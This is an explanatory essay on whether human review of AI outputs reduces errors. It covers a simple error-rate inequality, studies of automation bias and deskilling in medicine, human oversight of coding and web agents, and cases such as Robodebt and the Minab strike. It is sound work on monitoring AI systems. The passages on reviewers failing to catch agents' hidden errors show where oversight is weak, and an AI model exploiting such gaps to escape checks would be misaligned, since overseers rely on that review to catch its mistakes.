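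Let *e* be the share of a system's outputs that are wrong, *d* the share of those errors that the reviewer catches, and *f* the share of correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly overturns. Review reduces the number of errors only if

*e* × *d* > (1 − *e*) × *f*

A hypothetical bank uses software to decide 1,000 loan applications, and the software gets 20 wrong. A loan officer reviews all the decisions, corrects 10 of the errors and overturns 3 percent of the 980 correct decisions, or about 29. The bank ends up with 20 − 10 + 29 = 39 wrong decisions, nearly twice as many as without the officer. Errors increase even though the officer leaves 97 percent of the correct decisions in place, because the software makes 49 times as many correct decisions as wrong ones. The review would reduce the number of wrong decisions only if the officer overturned less than about 1 percent of the correct ones.

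That limit becomes stricter as software improves. If the software made only 2 errors in 1,000 decisions and the officer still caught half, the officer could overturn only about one correct decision in 1,000 without adding more errors than they removed.

The inequality counts all errors equally, but some do far more harm than others. At the bank, review would still be worthwhile if each error the officer caught did at least three times as much harm as each one the officer added. California's rule that a clinician must decide every refusal of care makes sense for this reason. A clinician who checks only the refusals that software proposes may approve some unnecessary treatment, but cannot add a wrongful refusal.

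In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians answered dermatology questions alone, then saw a language model's answer with its sources and could revise their own. Over 736 decisions, they corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones, and their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent.

The published counts also show how well the physicians reviewed the model's answers. The model was wrong in 92 cases (*e* = 12.5 percent), and the physicians reached the right answer in 31 of them (*d* = 34 percent). They reached a wrong answer in 67 of the 644 cases in which the model was right (*f* = about 10 percent). The physicians therefore made 128 errors, against 92 if they had accepted every answer. Exam-style questions probably overstate the model's performance, because they leave out whatever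 a doctor learns by examining the patient.

*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which the AI's prediction was wrong in only 120 of 5,264 assisted readings. Pathologists made their own diagnosis worse by adopting the AI's error in 12 of those 120 readings, so they were hard to mislead. But even reviewers who caught all 120 errors would do worse than the AI alone if they overturned more than 2.3 percent of its correct predictions.

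### People with AI, compared with either alone

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. In more than 95 percent of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, an arrangement close to what many laws require.

People working with AI did better than people alone by an average of 0.64 standard deviations, but 0.23 worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Adding people lowered performance by 0.54 when the AI alone was better than people, while adding AI raised performance by 0.46 when people alone were better. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust the AI.

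The first two rows of the table come from one of their examples, in which the same researchers used the same design for both tasks. The last row comes from a randomised trial of 50 physicians with OpenAI's GPT-4. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes the trial in a review of AI in diagnosis.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
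| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Answering dermatology questions | 70.8% | 87.5% | 82.6% |
| Diagnosing written cases (median score) | 74% | 92% | 76% |

The same team has since repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find and read the studies. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) covers 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. People with AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.35 worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI. The second figure is less certain because only 171 of the results allow that comparison, but the pattern is the same as in the earlier analysis. Combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, which suggests that having a person recheck the AI's whole answer may be a poor way to combine them.

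### Automation bias and fading skills

Automation bias, or relying too much on a system's output, lowers *d*. The most striking figures in Sánchez's review come from an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. Inexperienced readers rated about 80 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only about 20 percent when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82 and 46 percent.

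The researchers first showed the experts ten correct suggestions to build trust, then made 12 of the next 40 wrong, a far higher error rate than systems in clinical use have. The experiment shows that wrong suggestions can mislead experts, but not how often this happens in hospitals. The problem may not be specific to AI, since in another experiment wrong advice misled physicians about equally whether they thought it came from an AI or a human expert.

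An AI can also mislead supervisors by failing to flag a problem. In a small study, ten British breast-screening readers working unaided detected a median of 71 percent of the cancers that the AI missed, but only 39 percent when they worked with it.

Supervisors may also lose the skill they need to notice errors. A 2025 study compared colonoscopies performed without AI at four Polish centres before and after the centres introduced AI that points out possible growths. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent. The study covered 1,443 procedures by 19 experienced doctors, but each period lasted only three months, and the patients may have differed between the two periods.

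A Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had the AI, while they used it and after it was removed. Experienced doctors found polyps of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3 percent of patients before and 27.2 percent afterwards, a difference that could be due to chance. Inexperienced doctors found more while they had the AI, and afterwards were no worse than at the start. Neither study settles the question, because the two used different measures of success and the Norwegian trial included few doctors.

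Training with AI may help beginners. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025), a study of six doctors, found that those who had trained with AI did better later. A supervisor who only approves results is probably more likely to lose skill than a doctor who still performs every procedure.

### Checking the work of AI agents

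An AI agent can produce hundreds of lines of code or a long chain of actions, which takes more effort to check than a single score. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 agent systems in use, 74 percent of which still depended mainly on human evaluation.

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people each complete six programming tasks with a coding agent. Two of the tasks contained a planted defect that the automatic checks did not reveal. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions, but they fixed the defect in only 28 of 71 cases. In 34 of the other 43 cases, they rated their confidence in the result at 4 or 5 out of 5. An employer therefore can't rely on reviewers' confidence to identify bad reviews.

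A better display does not necessarily make supervisors more accurate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent that uses a web browser. In an early round, people working with the agent tried to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes and got it wrong in 10 of 12 attempts. The researchers then designed a display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The 12 people who tested it found errors faster, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right. Participants often accepted a wrong answer because the agent's procedure looked reasonable.

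Some agent errors are invisible in the finished work. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that reviewing outputs alone cannot reliably catch them and that people need to supervise agents while they run. That would take far more of a supervisor's time, and according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), a person cannot approve each action in a long task.

### Which older results still apply

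The exact figures from older experiments probably do not apply to current systems. The 2024 analysis covered mostly narrow prediction software, and the trial with GPT-4 used a model that current ones far surpass. Adding a person helped most on tasks where people outperformed the AI, and there are now fewer of those tasks because people have not improved as fast as AI has. The remaining errors are also likely to be harder to spot, because developers tend to fix the obvious ones first.

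Findings about human attention should stay valid for longer. People see less reason to check software that keeps succeeding, and better software succeeds more often. Most experiments ask people to find many errors in a short session. A supervisor who meets one serious error a month may do worse than participants, though an employee who knows the work well may do better. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that most controlled studies use artificial checking tasks, so there is little evidence from ordinary workplaces.

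### Robodebt, or what happens without the check

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows what can happen when an organisation removes human review. From 2015, the government used software to look for people who had claimed too much in benefits. The software spread a person's annual income from tax records evenly over the year's 26 fortnights, although entitlement depended on what the person earned in each fortnight.

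Suppose someone earned 2,000 Australian dollars a fortnight for half the year, then lost the job and claimed benefits for the other half. Their annual income was 26,000 dollars, so the software counted 1,000 dollars of income in every fortnight, including those without work. It then issued a demand to repay benefits the person had been entitled to.

Staff had previously investigated such discrepancies and could ask employers for payslips. Under the new scheme, recipients had to disprove the debt, sometimes with payslips from years earlier. Cases rose from about 20,000 a year to as many as 20,000 a week. In 2021 a federal judge put the unlawful debts at 1.76 billion dollars or more, claimed from about 433,000 people. A royal commission called the scheme "neither fair nor legal" in 2023.

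An official who looked at the payslips would have caught many of these errors, so *d* would have been high. But a reviewer at the end of the process could not have fixed the scheme's main fault, its unlawful method. Government lawyers had questioned the method in 2014, and some staff had warned their managers. The people with the power to stop the scheme did not act on those warnings.

### The strike on a school in Minab

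On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, a US missile struck a primary school in the Iranian city of Minab. The number of victims is disputed. IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026) puts it at 123 schoolchildren, while KEYT, a Californian television station, says Iranian state media reported 168 children and 14 adults.

The US military used the Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir. Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* explains that Maven combined radar, satellite and other data into one picture of the battlefield, identified the unit best placed to strike a target and proposed plans of attack. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that US and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours with Maven's help. That averages one every 86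 seconds, though many people work on targets at once and may have prepared some of them in advance.

Press accounts disagree about what caused the deadly strike on a school in Iran. IBTimes UK reports that an unreleased Pentagon review blamed outdated intelligence, cuts to staff who work to prevent civilian harm, and reliance on Palantir's system. In March, sources had told Semafor that people were at fault (*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*). The military's records still listed the school's site as part of a naval base. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026).

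Other reports describe warnings that nobody acted on. Three sources told CNN that officials had ignored repeated alerts to recheck old intelligence out of "expediency". The alerts appeared in the Pentagon's platform for developing targets, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that the military missed a note identifying the site as a school.

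The investigators' findings reached US Central Command in April. An official told KEYT that the delay since then was due to the need to examine failures going back years. Associated Press (2026) found no final accounting more than 120 days after the strike, and the Pentagon had still not published the findings by late November.

These accounts conflict less than their headlines suggest. An old record could have caused errors by both the software and the people who checked its output. Semafor notes that reviewers with outdated information had little reason to doubt the target, although newer satellite pictures showed new walls and a separate entrance. If the alerts existed, the software's warnings were better than the officials' response to them. But Maven may also have allowed commanders to strike faster than their staff could recheck the records. Former officials told O'Connor that the systems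 largely worked as programmed and that the people behind them may be unable to keep up.

The findings could show how long reviewers had for this target and whether they saw a warning. Without them, it isn't possible to say how much of the blame belongs to overreliance on AI. Anthropic's Claude reportedly ran in Maven at the time. Anthropic's chief executive said in June that a human makes the final decision, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026). That doesn't settle how much overreliance was to blame, because a person who sees only an outdated record can approve a strike on a school in good faith.

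### False comfort, or bad working conditions

Ben Green, then a researcher at the University of Michigan, thinks that laws rely on human oversight without evidence that it works. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 policy documents, including 23 laws or bills. Some restrict decisions made solely by software, some stress the official's discretion to override it, and some demand "meaningful" oversight. Green concludes that people cannot reliably do what any of these policies expect of them. In London, for example, police judged matches from a live face recognition system to be correct three times as often as they were.

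Green also objects that oversight policies make faulty systems seem safe and shift blame to junior staff. Detroit police arrested a man because of a false face recognition match, and the police chief later blamed a sloppy investigation, saying "it wasn't facial recognition that failed". He had admitted that the system was wrong 96 percent of the time. The detective could have been more careful, but the department's leaders chose to use the system.

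Alexander (2026), in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*, reports that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, an international body, suggested that retaining overall accountability is more important than having a person review each decision. This suits banks, which make many decisions too fast for that. But if the software wrongly refuses a customer, somebody still needs to notice the mistake, and a manager's accountability helps only if someone measures how often such mistakes happen.

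Defenders of human supervision reply that many failures result from bad design and heavy workloads. *LAAF* (2026) notes repeated warnings that review becomes a formality when reviewers are overloaded or the output reads fluently. The defenders' best evidence is a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening with 105,934 women, which Sánchez reviews. Radiologists supported by AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.0 under standard double reading, with 44 percent less reading. Cancers that appeared between screenings were no more common in the AI-supported group. Sánchez suggests that such tasks go well because a radiologist can quickly inspect the spot that the AI has marked, while checking a whole diagnosis takes nearly as much work as making one.

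The Swedish trial shows that human supervision can work, but it does not justify a law that assumes it will. Green would require a public agency to show in writing that using an algorithm is appropriate at all and that the planned oversight works. The agency could start using the algorithm only after public review and approval. This rightly puts the burden of proof on the agency, though the process could be slow for systems that change every few months.

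### What helps supervisors

The evidence that training people to use AI helps them catch its errors is weak. Green cites research in which automation bias persisted after training and after explicit instructions to verify the system. In a trial that Sánchez describes, wrong suggestions from a language model impaired the reasoning of 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of training in AI. The trial had no untrained group, so the training may have helped somewhat. Knowledge of the subject seems more useful. In the coding experiment, advanced programmers fixed 57 percent of the hidden defects and beginners fixed 17 percent, while experience with AI agents made no difference.

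More time per case probably helps. Dissanayake and colleagues found that participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks in which they resolved the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks in which they did not. Participants may have spent some of the extra time repairing the defect rather than finding it. At 10.8 minutes per case, a reviewer could handle 44 cases in an eight-hour day, far fewer than the recruiter's 400 applications in the earlier example.

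An organisation can save time by reviewing only the doubtful cases, if the system can identify them. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes two systems with almost the same accuracy. To reach the same reliability, people had to review 39.2 percent of one system's work and 29.6 percent of the other's.

Reviewers can also form their own view before they see the AI's. *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026) reports that wrong suggestions influenced some physicians, particularly when the suggestions appeared early and with little help in interpreting them. But forming a view first is not enough by itself. The dermatology physicians had all answered first, but they abandoned their own right answer in 15 of 23 cases when they thought a source supported the model's wrong answer, and in 2 of 25 when they saw no such support.

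Test cases with known errors may keep reviewers alert. Airport security services use them, inserting images of fake weapons into X-ray scans of real bags. In the coding experiment, participants who had just seen the agent visibly fail resolved 12 of 24 hidden defects in the next task. When the agent completed one task correctly in between, participants resolved only 1 of 11. These numbers are small, but they suggest that the effect of an occasional test would wear off quickly. Participants also resolved more defects after seeing their results, going from 10 of 36 in the first round to 18 of 35 in the second, though practice could explain some of the improvement.

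Many organisations could easily record how often reviewers override the system. Sánchez proposes this override rate as a safety indicator but says researchers still need to validate it. A rate near zero may mean that reviewers approve everything or that the system is nearly always right. A higher rate can be just as misleading. The loan officer in the first example looks conscientious for overturning 39 decisions in 1,000, but those overrides nearly double the bank's errors. Green cites evidence that American judges often override recommendations to release defendants, and are harsher in doing so when the defendant is Black.

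The bank can estimate *d* and *f* for its own staff, which it can't do from override rates, by giving them test cases that include both wrong and correct decisions and whose right answers it knows. It would need several hundred correct cases to tell an *f* of 1 percent from one of 3 percent, so it might have to pool the results of several reviewers. If the inequality fails for routine loans but holds for, say, self-employed applicants, the bank could let the software decide the routine loans and give its officers more time for the others.
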